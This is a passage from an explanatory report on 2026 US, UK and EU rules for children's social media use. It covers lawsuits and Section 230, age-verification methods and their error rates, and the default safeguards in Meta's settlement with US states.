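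In their lawsuits against AB 1709, filed on 4 November, the companies put more weight on their own rights. Meta accuses California of making itself "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech" (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). Google emphasises parental choice, which is a stronger argument against AB 1709 than against SB 976, because SB 976 allows parents to consent.

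### How lawsuits get around Section 230

Companies also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. If a stranger uploads a clip that promotes starving, the girl's parents can sue the stranger but usually cannot sue Clipwheel for hosting it.

Plaintiffs try to avoid this by suing over the company's own conduct, such as a dangerous feature or a missing warning. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was moving. The claim could go ahead because it concerned a tool Snap had built, not anything a user had posted.

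The line is harder to draw for recommendations. If autoplay served the girl 200 diet clips, the design and the clips would both have contributed to the harm. Companies argue that such claims are really about the clips, since an endless feed of football would not have given her an eating disorder. That argument is good against a claim about eating disorders but weaker against one about lost sleep.

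The Third Circuit took a different approach in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. Relying on *Moody*, the court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. Under this reasoning, a company that claims First Amendment protection for its feed as its own speech weakens its defense under Section 230, which covers other people's speech. Companies can answer that a newspaper editor both expresses a view and publishes other people's words, and that Section 230 was meant to protect that kind of editing.

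Companies now use Section 230 to challenge state laws as well as to defend against private lawsuits. Google argues that Section 230 overrides the limits on feeds and autoplay in California's AB 1709, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026).

On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 lawsuits over social media addiction proceed without settling how far Section 230 covers platform design, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*. The court held that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Meta therefore could not appeal at that stage, and a company in its position may have to go through a trial before an appeals court hears its Section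 230 argument.

### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

Two juries decided cases against Meta in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a young woman identified in court as K.G.M. sued over her compulsive use of Instagram and YouTube since childhood. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

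New Mexico sued Meta under the state's consumer protection law. The jury found that the company had misled the public about how safe its services were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. Part of the case depended on Meta's own statements rather than users' posts. Meta said it would appeal this verdict and the one in Los Angeles, and Google said it would appeal the Los Angeles verdict.

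The Los Angeles verdict suggests that jurors can accept a claim about design even when the evidence on average effects is weak. They had to decide whether the apps had contributed substantially to one woman's problems. Like the finding at Molly Russell's inquest, the verdict therefore does not show how common such harm is.

Six million dollars is a trivial sum for Meta, but 2,400 awards of that size would total $14.4 billion, though many plaintiffs would lose or receive less. The risk gives companies a reason to change their products even where no law requires it. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by US states, according to KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026).

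### Bills in Congress and EPIC's model code

Congress could replace this patchwork with one national rule. The best-known proposal is the Kids Online Safety Act, which the Senate passed by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. The House did not vote on it, and senators reintroduced it in 2025. The Senate bill would require platforms to take reasonable care to design features that prevent harms to minors, such as eating disorders and compulsive use, and to let minors opt out of personalised recommendations. Critics fear that companies would remove lawful posts about those subjects as a precaution, which resembles the problem with California's risk assessments. A House version from December 2025 dropped this duty of care and would override many state laws.

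The simpler Kids Off Social Media Act would ban accounts for under-13s and personalised recommendations for under-17s. A Senate committee approved it in February 2025. Both bills will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, though supporters can reintroduce them. If a weak federal law overrode California's SB 976 and AB 1709, children there could have less protection than they do now.

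On 3 December 2026, EPIC and the youth campaign Design It For Us published a new version of EPIC's model design code, which gives state legislators another option. Companies would have to turn off addictive feeds and other harmful features by default for all users, including adults. Users would go through age assurance only if the company offered such a feature and they asked for it. On Clipwheel, a 40-year-old could watch clips from the accounts she follows without proving her age, and would face a check only if she wanted the personalised feed.

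EPIC thinks this approach is the most likely to survive First Amendment and Section 230 challenges. It lets adults use the service anonymously and doesn't require companies to judge which content is harmful. But New York's law already lets adults decline the age check and keep a non-personalised feed, so the privacy advantage may be smaller than it seems. This approach would also change the default feed for every adult in the state. If the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court decides that personalised ranking is speech, the state would find that change harder to justify than a rule for children alone.

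## How can a service tell that a user is a child?

A company has to find out which of its users a rule covers, whether the rule protects under-13s, under-16s or under-18s. Often it has only the date of birth that each user typed in. It can learn more through age verification, which uses a dependable record such as a passport, through age estimation, which usually uses the face, or through age inference, which uses behaviour. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted over 69 million completed age checks at 32 services in Britain between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

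### Birthdays, documents and records

Asking users for their date of birth is the cheapest method and needs no other data. It helps children who answer honestly, but a 12-year-old can get around it by entering an earlier birth year. Ofcom classes it as not capable of being highly effective.

For a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence. Software looks for signs of forgery, reads the date of birth, and compares the portrait with a live image of the user's face. The company or its contractor handles a name, a document number and a portrait, although Clipwheel only needs to know whether the user is a child. The live image makes it harder for a child to borrow a document, but an older brother can still pass the check and then hand over the account. Any method that checks only once has this weakness.

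Banks and phone companies already know many people's ages. Biometric Update's *Ofcom publishes highly anticipated age assurance statement* describes several checks that use their records. A user can log in to her bank and let it confirm that she is old enough, so Clipwheel doesn't need to see her birthday. If a customer has already proved to her phone network that she is an adult in order to unblock adult sites, the network can confirm this. A working credit card is also evidence of adulthood, because British banks issue them only to adults. A contractor can also estimate someone's age from the other services where they have used their email address, such as a mortgage lender.

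The video app learns very little about the user from these checks. They show that an adult holds the account, but not that the adult is the one using the phone, so a child whose father pays for her phone may pass.

### Faces and behaviour

*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes the method in four steps. Software finds the face in the camera image, then checks that it belongs to a living person and not a photograph or a replayed video. A model trained on faces of known age estimates the person's age, and the company applies its own rule to turn the estimate into a decision. The method does not require the company to keep the image or know who the person is.

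A child might try to get past the camera with a picture or an older friend's face. The liveness check guards only against the picture. Ofcom found that some services had left out the liveness check or the safety margin that its guidance recommends.

Age inference estimates a user's age from account activity, without a camera. Clipwheel might notice that an account registered to a 25-year-old is inactive during school hours, follows pupils at one school and receives wishes for a happy 14th birthday. This requires detailed behavioural records, which privacy rules otherwise discourage companies from keeping on children. The method may miss children who share a parent's account or whose tastes resemble an adult's.

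Inference also works only after a child has signed up and used the service for a while, so it cannot keep her out, as Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) points out. Ofcom also found that some of these systems may have missed large numbers of children. Australia, which has a minimum age of 16 for social media, lets platforms use inference, but Griffiths (2026), in *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott*, wrote for Ofcom that the Australian evidence does not yet show that inference can enforce such a limit effectively and privately. Inference is more useful as a second check, because it can detect when a child has taken over an older brother's account.

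### A parent's word and a reusable proof

A company can also ask a parent for the child's age, once the parent has proved that she is an adult by one of the methods above. The company then holds data about two people, and it also needs evidence of custody to confirm that the adult is the child's parent. A child can recruit a willing adult or pose as her own mother, and some parents will give a false age so that their child can have the account.

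With a reusable proof of age, a digital identity service checks a person's age once, perhaps with a passport, so that each app doesn't have to. The service stores the proof on her phone. When Clipwheel requests it, the phone sends only confirmation that she is over 16. The proof is only as reliable as the original check, and a child who can unlock her older sister's phone may be able to use her sister's proof.

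### The two errors

Each of these checks can wrongly pass a child who is too young or block someone who is old enough. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) calls the first error a false positive and the second a false negative.

Suppose 10,000 people try to use Clipwheel, which has an age limit of 16, and 1,000 of them are under 16. The age check passes 8% of the children and blocks 5% of the others.

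| | Passed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 under-16s | 80 | 920 |
| 9,000 older users | 8,550 | 450 |

The check blocks 92% of the children, but about a third of the people it blocks (450 of 1,370) are old enough to use the app. That share depends on how many of the app's users are children. On a cookery app where only 100 of 10,000 users are under 16, the same check would block 92 children and 495 older users, so about five in six of its refusals would be mistakes. A company therefore cannot work out from a vendor's accuracy figure alone what share of its refusals will be mistakes.

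Face estimation is hardest near the age limit because a small error can put someone on the wrong side of it. If the limit is 16, overestimating a 15-year-old's age by one year gives the wrong result, while a three-year error for a 40-year-old makes no difference. Companies therefore set a "challenge age" above the legal limit, as shops do when they ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25. Anyone whose estimated age is below the challenge age has to go through another check.

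The next table shows the effect for hypothetical software whose estimates follow a bell curve around the true age, with an average error of two years.

| True age | Passes the camera if the cut-off is 16 | Passes the camera if the cut-off is 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | Under 1% |
| 14 | 21% | 2% |
| 15 | 34% | 5% |
| 17 | 66% | 21% |
| 20 | 95% | 66% |
| 25 | Almost 100% | 99% |

When face estimation is used with no margin above the age limit, a third of 15-year-olds get in. A three-year margin cuts that to about one in twenty, but four in five 17-year-olds and a third of 20-year-olds then need a second check. Most people just over the limit therefore still have to show a document after the face check.

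### How accurate is face estimation?

NIST tests software from many companies on about eleven million official photographs of people whose ages it knows. Rijo reports that the lowest average error on one set of visa photographs fell from 4.27 years with 2014 software to 3.08 years with 2024 software. Newer products do better. In NIST's update of 15 May 2026, the lowest false positive rate for an age limit of 18 and a challenge age of 25 was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

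A seven-year margin improves that figure. Separating younger children from teenagers is harder. In October 2024, software from the British company Yoti had the lowest average error for 13- to 16-year-olds, at 1.88 years, but it placed only 57% of them in that age band, as Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports. It also wrongly placed 8.3% of 8- to 12-year-olds in that band.

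A low average error does not guarantee few false positives. ROC (2026), an American vendor, advertises the lowest average error for 13- to 16-year-olds in NIST's February 2026 results. The same software ranked 15th on false positives for 8- to 12-year-olds, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. A company choosing software to keep young children out should give more weight to the false-positive ranking.

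Larger margins wrongly send more adults to another check. Rijo reports that when NIST raised the challenge age from 25 to 31, one vendor's false positive rate fell from 2.9% to 0.3%, but the share of adults wrongly sent to another check rose from 8.2% to 19.9%.

Estimates for the same person also vary from day to day. When NIST ran the software on one man's daily self-portraits, even the most consistent product's estimates had a standard deviation of more than two years. This gives companies a reason to limit retries. If a child had an independent 8% chance of passing each time, she would have a 34% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

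NIST tests the software on its own. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), a presentation of the programme, lists liveness checks and fallbacks as out of scope, so the results do not show how many children a complete system would stop.

Australia's government-funded trial in 2025 came closer to doing so. It covered more than 60 products from 48 providers and included tests on school pupils. It concluded that age checks could be private, efficient and effective, but that no single method suited every case. In its early results, face estimates fell within 18 months of the true age for 85% of pupils. That is good for this technology, but the errors were larger for the other 15%, and even an 18-month error is enough to put a 15-year-old's estimated age at 16.

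### Differences by sex and skin tone

In NIST's 2024 tests, every product made larger errors for women than for men. Hanaoka reports that by April 2025, the average error across groups ranged from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. NIST uses region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, so these results are only indirect evidence about skin tone.

Averages can hide much larger gaps between groups. Rijo describes one 2024 product that judged 6% of 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe to be 25 or older, compared with 84% of those born in West Africa. The seven-year margin was almost useless for the second group. Software that underestimates a group's ages sends more adults in that group for further checks.

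The gaps in accuracy between demographic groups are shrinking. In early 2026, ROC's software had an average error of 2.5 years for West African men and 2.9 for West African women, and Biometric Update reports that the gaps are generally smaller in the newest products. Part of the remaining problem is a shortage of suitable face images for training and testing, the subject of DSIT's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026). More photographs of children from under-represented groups would help, but collecting them creates a privacy problem.

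### The accuracy thresholds in Meta's settlement

Meta's August 2026 settlement with the American states gives the company a year to become able to tell under-13s, teenagers and adults apart and meet set accuracy thresholds, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). For each group, such thresholds need to limit both how many members Meta misses and how many other people it wrongly includes. Otherwise, Meta could identify every teenager by classifying all users as teenagers.

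Under the settlement, an independent auditor will have access to the company's raw data. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that works on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents and researchers won't be able to see what could be the best evidence yet on age checks at a large platform.

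### Which checks does Ofcom accept?

Ofcom judges a method of checking age on technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. This means the method should get ages right, keep working when conditions vary or users try to cheat, give reproducible results, and avoid bias against particular groups. Ofcom's guidance on checking whether users are 18 or over lists seven acceptable methods but sets no numerical pass mark.

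Britain plans to bar under-16s from certain social media services in 2027, so the government asked which methods would work at the lower age. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) appeared on 29 October. Love Ballymena's *UK social media ban* (2026) lists the four methods it accepts:

- matching a photo identity document with a live image
- confirming age from bank records
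- using a digital identity service
- estimating age from the face, with another check for anyone near the limit

Ofcom's list of four accepted age checks for the UK's under-16 social media ban excludes credit card, phone network and email checks because they can show only that someone is 18. Ofcom also rejected self-declaration, contract terms and parental consent, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Ofcom names four age checks for the UK’s under-16 social media ban*. Companies may choose among the accepted methods, and the government intends to settle the detailed rules by the end of 2026.

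Ofcom's acceptance of face estimation is a change. Biometric Update's *UK peers slam Ofcom refusal to require biometric age estimation* reports that in 2024 Ofcom saw little independent evidence that any tool could reliably tell children of different ages apart. Ofcom still warns that face estimates can be wrong by several years for users around 16, so its acceptance of the method depends heavily on the second check.

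Ofcom left out age signals, the age bands that an operating system or app store passes to an app. Baker (2026), a privacy campaigner, objects that these would expose less data. However, Ofcom is already investigating whether one company's device-level checks are good enough for pornography sites (Burt, 2026: *Aylo’s device-level age checks may not meet ‘highly-effective’ bar*).

### The EU's app and the international standard

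The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors also reject self-declaration. They allow estimation for some medium risks but favour verification for the highest risks, such as pornography. To make verification less intrusive, the Commission published a design for an age verification app in July 2025.

A user proves her age to a trusted issuer, for example through a national identity scheme. The issuer sends an app on her phone a batch of proofs, which show that she is above a certain age without revealing her name or birthday. When a site asks for her age, the app hands over one proof and never uses it again, so two sites cannot compare proofs and discover that they share a visitor. The issuer does not learn where she uses the proofs. The first version of the app confirmed that users were adults, but countries can adapt it to other age limits.

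An issuer that works with a site could still recognise a proof that it signed. To prevent this, the design uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique that lets the phone show that it holds a valid proof without revealing the proof itself.

Strong anonymity makes it harder to detect adults sharing their proofs of age with children. If nobody can link separate uses of an adult's phone, nobody can see that it has been used to pass age checks for 20 children. Tying the proofs to one device and asking for a fingerprint or PIN limit this sharing, but they do not stop an adult who wants to help a child pass.

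Rijo notes that an international standard, ISO/IEC 27566, covers the vocabulary, architecture and benchmarking of age assurance. Common measurements would make vendors' claims easier to compare. Regulators would still have to decide how many children a check may let through and how many older users it may turn away.

### Privacy

Campaigners mainly object that a rule meant for children makes adults prove their age too. The British government's fact sheet *New rules to protect children online* says adults may be exempt if their account is more than 16 years old, is linked to a credit card, or uses an email address whose owner's age has been confirmed by another check. But Ofcom expects many other adults to need a check.

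Each check creates data that someone could steal or reuse. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had breached one of its contractors and might have obtained identity photographs from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to appeal decisions about their age. Companies can reduce this risk by deleting images at once or receiving only a yes or no. The EU app's design largely enforces such protections, but where a company merely promises to delete a passport scan, users have to trust it. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* requires pornography providers to record how they considered privacy law when choosing a method. A regulator can inspect these records, but they do not prevent a leak.

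Some people also fear that users will stop reading about sensitive subjects if they must first show a passport, even when the site never sees their name. Double-blind proofs address the technical part of this objection, but people who doubt that the system works as described may still stay away.

### Exclusion

Some people who are old enough to pass an age check cannot prove their age. Love Ballymena reports that about 94% of people in Britain aged 16 and over have a passport or driving licence, but around 150,000 16- and 17-year-olds have neither. Stanciuc gives the 94% as a share of 16- and 17-year-olds, which fits poorly with the second figure. About 90% of 16- and 17-year-olds have a bank account, which gives some of them another way to prove their age. But all four of Ofcom's methods rely on photo identification at some stage, and Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for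 social media age checks* reports that teenagers without it will probably have to get it.

Offering several ways to check age reduces the problem, and the services in Ofcom's July report offered three on average. A 17-year-old whom a face scan estimates to be 14 also needs a way to appeal. Some of those services had no appeal process, and only six of the 32 could give Ofcom figures on successful appeals. These records are not enough to work out how many older users the checks wrongly turn away.

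### How many children get round the checks?

Ofcom's research suggests that circumvention of age checks is low, though Ofcom warns that children may not admit to it. Another British report found that people often see the checks as easy to get round, according to Biometric Update's *Opinions on UK Online Safety Act emphasize importance of enforcement*. Both findings could be true, because some children may know how to avoid the checks but choose not to.

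In Ofcom's sample, 57.8% of those who completed an age check were judged to be over 18 or above the challenge age, but nobody recorded their true ages, so this figure doesn't show how accurate the checks were. Ofcom plans to publish research on how children get round the restrictions within a year of the under-16 ban taking effect, according to *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026).

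### Protecting everyone until they show they are adults

A company can avoid many age checks by giving everyone the child-safe version and asking for proof of age only from users who want a different version, as Ofcom's code and EPIC's model code allow. Some social media companies check a user's age only when the user tries to open adult material.

Suppose that, of the 10,000 people in the earlier example, only 2,000 older users and 300 children ask for the unrestricted version. At the same error rates, the check would wrongly refuse 100 older users instead of 450 and pass 24 children instead of 80. Anyone refused could still use the restricted version.

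Giving everyone a safe version by default inconveniences adults who want the restricted features but don't want to prove their age. The number of adults affected depends on what the company restricts. Few would miss night-time notifications, but many might prove their age to get a personalised feed back, which would remove most of the privacy advantage. A single safe version also cannot suit both a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old, and the company would have to learn more about users' ages to offer different ones. Nor can this approach enforce a minimum age for having an account, because a company that must keep under-16s out has to check people's ages before letting them in.

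## Which safeguards have platforms switched on by default, and do they work?

A protected version of an app helps only the people who stay in it, and most people keep the settings they start with. In December 2021 Instagram launched Take a Break, a reminder to stop scrolling that users had to switch on. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified in August 2026 that 0.18% of teenage users turned it on in the first half of 2022, according to Novaknown's *Instagram’s Teen ‘Break’ Was Mostly a Reminder Nobody Turned On* (2026). At that rate, 270 of Clipwheel's 150,000 14-year-olds would get the reminder.

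PBS reports that Meta has since switched the reminder on by default for teenagers, although they can swipe it away. Far more teenagers should see it as a result, but the change doesn't show how many stop scrolling.

### Options, defaults, parental locks and fixed rules

Clipwheel could limit autoplay in four ways. If the limit is an option, autoplay runs until the girl finds the switch and turns it off. If the limit is a default, autoplay is off unless she turns it on. With a parental lock, autoplay is off unless a parent turns it on. Under a fixed rule, nobody under 18 gets autoplay, even if the girl and her parents want it.

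Laws on personalised feeds vary in the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users the option to turn personalisation off, Britain's data code requires it to be off by default, New York's law requires a parental lock, and California's AB 1709 sets a fixed rule.

The same setting can be stricter for younger teenagers. Instagram puts 13- to 17-year-olds into Teen Accounts, which are private by default. Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts* explains that under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen any of the settings, so the private setting is locked for a 14-year-old, while a 16-year-old can make the account public. Meta says Instagram's content filter, which is modelled on film ratings for ages 13 and over, stays locked until 18.

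A safeguard's effectiveness also depends on how easily a user can dismiss it. A default reminder that disappears with one swipe may protect fewer children than an option that the app offers clearly every few months.

### The Meta settlement

The most detailed set of safeguards for teenagers comes from an agreement between Meta and the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. They had sued Meta, accusing it of encouraging excessive use, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from under-13s. A federal judge in Oakland, California, approved the agreement on 26 August 2026, eight days after the trial began. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

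The table classifies the main measures for 13- to 17-year-olds on Instagram and Facebook. It is based on a clause-by-clause account by PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, and an analysis by EFF (2026).

| Measure | Type | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day | Parental lock | Covers both apps together; messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count |
| Block from midnight to 6 a.m. | Parental lock | Messaging still works |
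| No push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days | Parental lock | Messages are exempt in school hours, and security alerts at any time |
| A notice after 15 minutes of continuous use, and pauses at 60 and 90 minutes a day | Parental lock | The interruptions must become longer or more prominent |
| Hidden like counts | Parental lock | Applies to the teenager's own posts and other people's |
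| Non-personalised feed | Option | Shows followed accounts in order of time; a parent can require it |
| Autoplay off | Option | A parent can require it |
| No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Fixed rule | Filters that turn a face into an elf or a puppy are still allowed |

Official descriptions can make the measures sound stricter than they are. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office calls the two-hour limit a "hard cap" in *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). The state attorneys general and Meta call it a default in their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), and a parent can lift it. The California Attorney General's Office lists a "ban" on displaying likes to under-18s in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), but a parent can reverse that too.

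The settlement is strictest about when and for how long teenagers use the apps. Changes to the feed and autoplay, which affect what they see next, are only optional. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told ABC News in *Meta's new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026) that he was disappointed the settlement did not turn off recommendation algorithms by default. Endless scrolling also remains, as Jennifer King of Stanford pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix, although the pauses will interrupt it.

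Meta also promised to keep breaking up runs of posts that are acceptable individually but may be harmful in volume, including posts about nutrition, weight loss, muscular bodies and living with mental distress. Limiting repeats in this way could help the girl whose Clipwheel feed has filled with diet clips. However, Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director and the trial's first witness, objects that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm".

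Most of the safeguards were not yet in place by early December. Meta has until late December to introduce the pauses and the non-personalised feed, and until late February 2027 to make most of the other product changes. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 2 December that the first measures, including the feed, would arrive that month and others in 2027.

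Most of the terms last ten years, but the daily limit and night block last only five unless Meta's rivals accept similar rules. They all apply only in the participating states and territories. Holt (2026), in *Meta's latest teen safety commitments are US-only (for now)*, reports that the British government now wants time limits for teenagers on the two apps as well.

### What Meta pays, and how it depends on rivals

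Reports put the cost at either $17.1 billion or about $18 billion. PPC Land added up the payment schedules attached to the agreement:

- $11.66 billion guaranteed over ten years
- $5.02 billion that depends on Meta's rivals
- $75 million for the states' legal costs
- $459 million to settle a separate dispute over Facebook data, including the data obtained by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica

These come to about $17.2 billion, close to the states' figure, with a guaranteed minimum of about $12.2 billion. Texas, which made its own deal with Meta for over $1 billion, accounts for most of the remaining difference. JURIST combines the two deals for a total of roughly $18 billion. Meta's announcement also uses the larger figure and counts 52 attorneys general instead of 51. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the Texas deal also includes a two-hour limit.

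The states receive the $5.02 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube are all subject to equivalent limits and age checks through a settlement, a law or a voluntary commitment that an independent auditor certifies. Any of the three with annual profits above $10 billion must also owe the states comparable sums. Meta keeps the share of any state that never meets these conditions. EFF objects that this gives attorneys general a financial reason to press for the same age checks and restrictions across the industry.

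If such rules bound all three companies, Meta's limits would tighten. The night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and each app would have a limit of one hour a day, with a combined maximum of two hours. A teenager who now spends two hours a day on Instagram alone would lose half that time, while one who splits two hours evenly between Instagram and Facebook would lose none.

### Teen defaults on TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat

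In an open letter, Meta (2026) urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Two days after the settlement, those two companies and Snap had not said whether they would, according to *TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success of US states' deal* (Swift, 2026).

TikTok has since accepted similar terms in Alabama. To avoid a trial there, it agreed in September to pay $100 million, limit the state's teenagers to two hours a day, block them between midnight and 6 a.m., and suspend notifications during school hours. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok agrees to teen usage restrictions in Alabama*, adds that YouTube has ruled out such measures. Mallon (2026), in *Alabama teens getting their own version of TikTok under sweeping $100M deal*, reports that the deal will also end the personalised "For You" page for teenagers in the state. That goes well beyond what Meta agreed to for feeds.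 Elsewhere, TikTok's best-known time control is the 60-minute daily limit it introduced for under-18s in 2023, which teenagers could get past by entering a code.

YouTube makes under-18s' uploads private and turns autoplay off by default, whereas Meta has agreed only to an option. Parents can also set a daily time limit for Shorts, YouTube's scrolling feed of brief videos, or turn the feed off by setting the limit to zero. This protects only children whose parents find and use the setting. YouTube also limits repeated recommendations of videos that could harm teenagers who watch many of them, according to PPC Land.

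Snap's latest commitments in Britain, agreed with Ofcom, are measures against grooming. They do not limit time spent on the app or change how a feed ranks videos.

A 14-year-old who uses all four apps may therefore find autoplay turned off on one, a time limit on another and stricter contact settings on a third. The default safeguards also depend on where she lives.

### Do daily limits and pauses reduce use?

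A limit that teenagers can override has little effect. When TikTok tested its 60-minute limit, average use among teenagers fell 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024. In the Carleton experiments, young adults who agreed to keep to 30 minutes a day mostly went over that limit.

Meta's limit should do more because the app will stop working and a teenager cannot unlock it alone. But nobody has published a trial of an enforced limit like this one, and there are several ways around it. A teenager who has used up two hours on Reels, Instagram's short videos, can still watch a 25-minute video, message friends or open another app. If she cuts her time on Instagram from three hours to two but spends half of the freed hour on TikTok, her total falls by 30 minutes instead of 60. Meta warns in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General*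 (2026) that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". That is a good reason to limit use across several apps, though it also serves Meta's interest in avoiding limits that its rivals don't face.

The two-hour limit affects only heavy users. The girl on Clipwheel watches her 200 clips in about an hour, so the limit would change nothing for her. If a tenth of those clips promoted extreme dieting, she would still see 20 a day. Béjar compares the rule to allowing two hours of cigarettes a day.

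New Mexico, which is not part of the settlement, won a court order against Meta that includes a limit of 90 hours a month for under-18s, PPC Land reports. That averages three hours a day, but a teenager could use the apps for nine hours on each of ten days and stay within the limit.

There is even less evidence about pauses. The 0.18% figure shows that teenagers rarely ask for reminders, but not whether reminders work when everyone gets them. The European Commission has argued that children easily dismiss TikTok's reminders. Meta's pauses must become longer or more prominent as use continues, which may make them harder to ignore or may just annoy people. Meta must give the auditor separate results for teenagers who average at least 60 and at least 90 minutes a day, which should let the auditor see whether the pauses reach the heaviest users.

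### Night blocks and notifications

The trials and British pilots that linked less late-evening screen use to better sleep had children stop at around 9 p.m., three hours before Meta's block starts. Under the settlement, a 14-year-old who has to get up at 6:30 can scroll until midnight, which leaves at most six and a half hours for sleep. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube were bound by similar rules, the block would start at 10 p.m., much closer to the time researchers have tested.

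Muting notifications has some experimental support, though not among children. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned 237 people to different notification schedules for two weeks. Those who received notifications in three batches a day reported better moods and more control over their phones than those who received them as usual. People who received none gained little and became more anxious about missing out. Meta's night and school-hours muting resembles batching more than a complete block, which is encouraging. However, the experiment changed notifications from every app, while Meta will mute only its own.

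### Autoplay, like counts and filters

Turning off autoplay can shorten viewing, at least on Netflix. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Schaffner and colleagues (2025) found that disabling autoplay reduced both daily viewing and session length among 76 American Netflix users. The effect could be smaller for teenagers on short-video apps, because they already swipe every few seconds, whereas a Netflix viewer gets a natural pause at the end of a 45-minute episode.

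Facebook tested hiding likes and saw no change in users' overall well-being, according to internal research that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. Hiding likes may still spare some teenagers an unpleasant comparison, but there is little reason to expect a large benefit. The ban on cosmetic-surgery filters could plausibly protect body image, but no trial has measured its effect on teenagers' health.

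### What happens when the ranking is off?

The largest experiment on chronological feeds took place around the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some consenting adults on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed for three months. These users spent substantially less time on the apps than people who kept the ranked feed. They also saw more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

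The experiment shows that removing the ranking can reduce use while making part of the feed worse. It provides little evidence about the effects on a 14-year-old's sleep or eating, because the researchers studied adults and politics, and because recommended short videos now fill much more of Instagram than they did in 2020.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told an Australian briefing in September 2026 that engagement falls when ranking is off (Stanciuc, 2026, *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*). That agrees with the experiment, but lower engagement doesn't show whether people are better off. A teenager who leaves Instagram sooner might go to bed, or might open TikTok because Instagram has become dull.

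Meta also has a commercial reason to make the feed optional rather than the default, because it lowers engagement. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University calls making the feed optional a missed opportunity, because few users change their settings. She would have preferred a feed that users build from topics and people they choose, an approach the Knight-Georgetown Institute's work also suggests.

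Meta's option is stronger than most. The company must offer it within 10 days of identifying a new teenager's account and again every 90 days, unless the teenager turns the reminders off, and must not steer the choice. Hutchinson reports that on Instagram the option will cover the home feed, Reels or both, but a teenager who chooses it can still open the algorithmic feed. If Meta publishes how many teenagers accept, the figure will help show how much a clear, repeated offer can achieve.

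### Independent tests of Teen Accounts

A safeguard can also fail because it doesn't work as described. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, a September 2025 report by Béjar, academic researchers and several campaign groups, tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools on test accounts. It rated 30 as ineffective or no longer available, nine as helpful but limited, and eight as working properly.

Meta replied that the report misrepresented its tools, and said that teenagers in Teen Accounts saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Both sides could be partly right, because a filter that a persistent tester can get past may still lower the average teenager's exposure. But outsiders could not check the data behind Meta's reply, while the testers described what they did. The count of 30 failures is also an imperfect measure because it gives every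 tool equal weight, although a failed block on messages from strangers matters much more than a failed reminder.

More recently, the Cybersafety Research Center audited dozens of safety tools from Meta and other companies and said most fell short, according to Fortune's *You only get like two hours of alcohol* (2026). The centre's Yaël Eisenstat told PBS it was too early to say whether the settlement would bring the changes she wanted.

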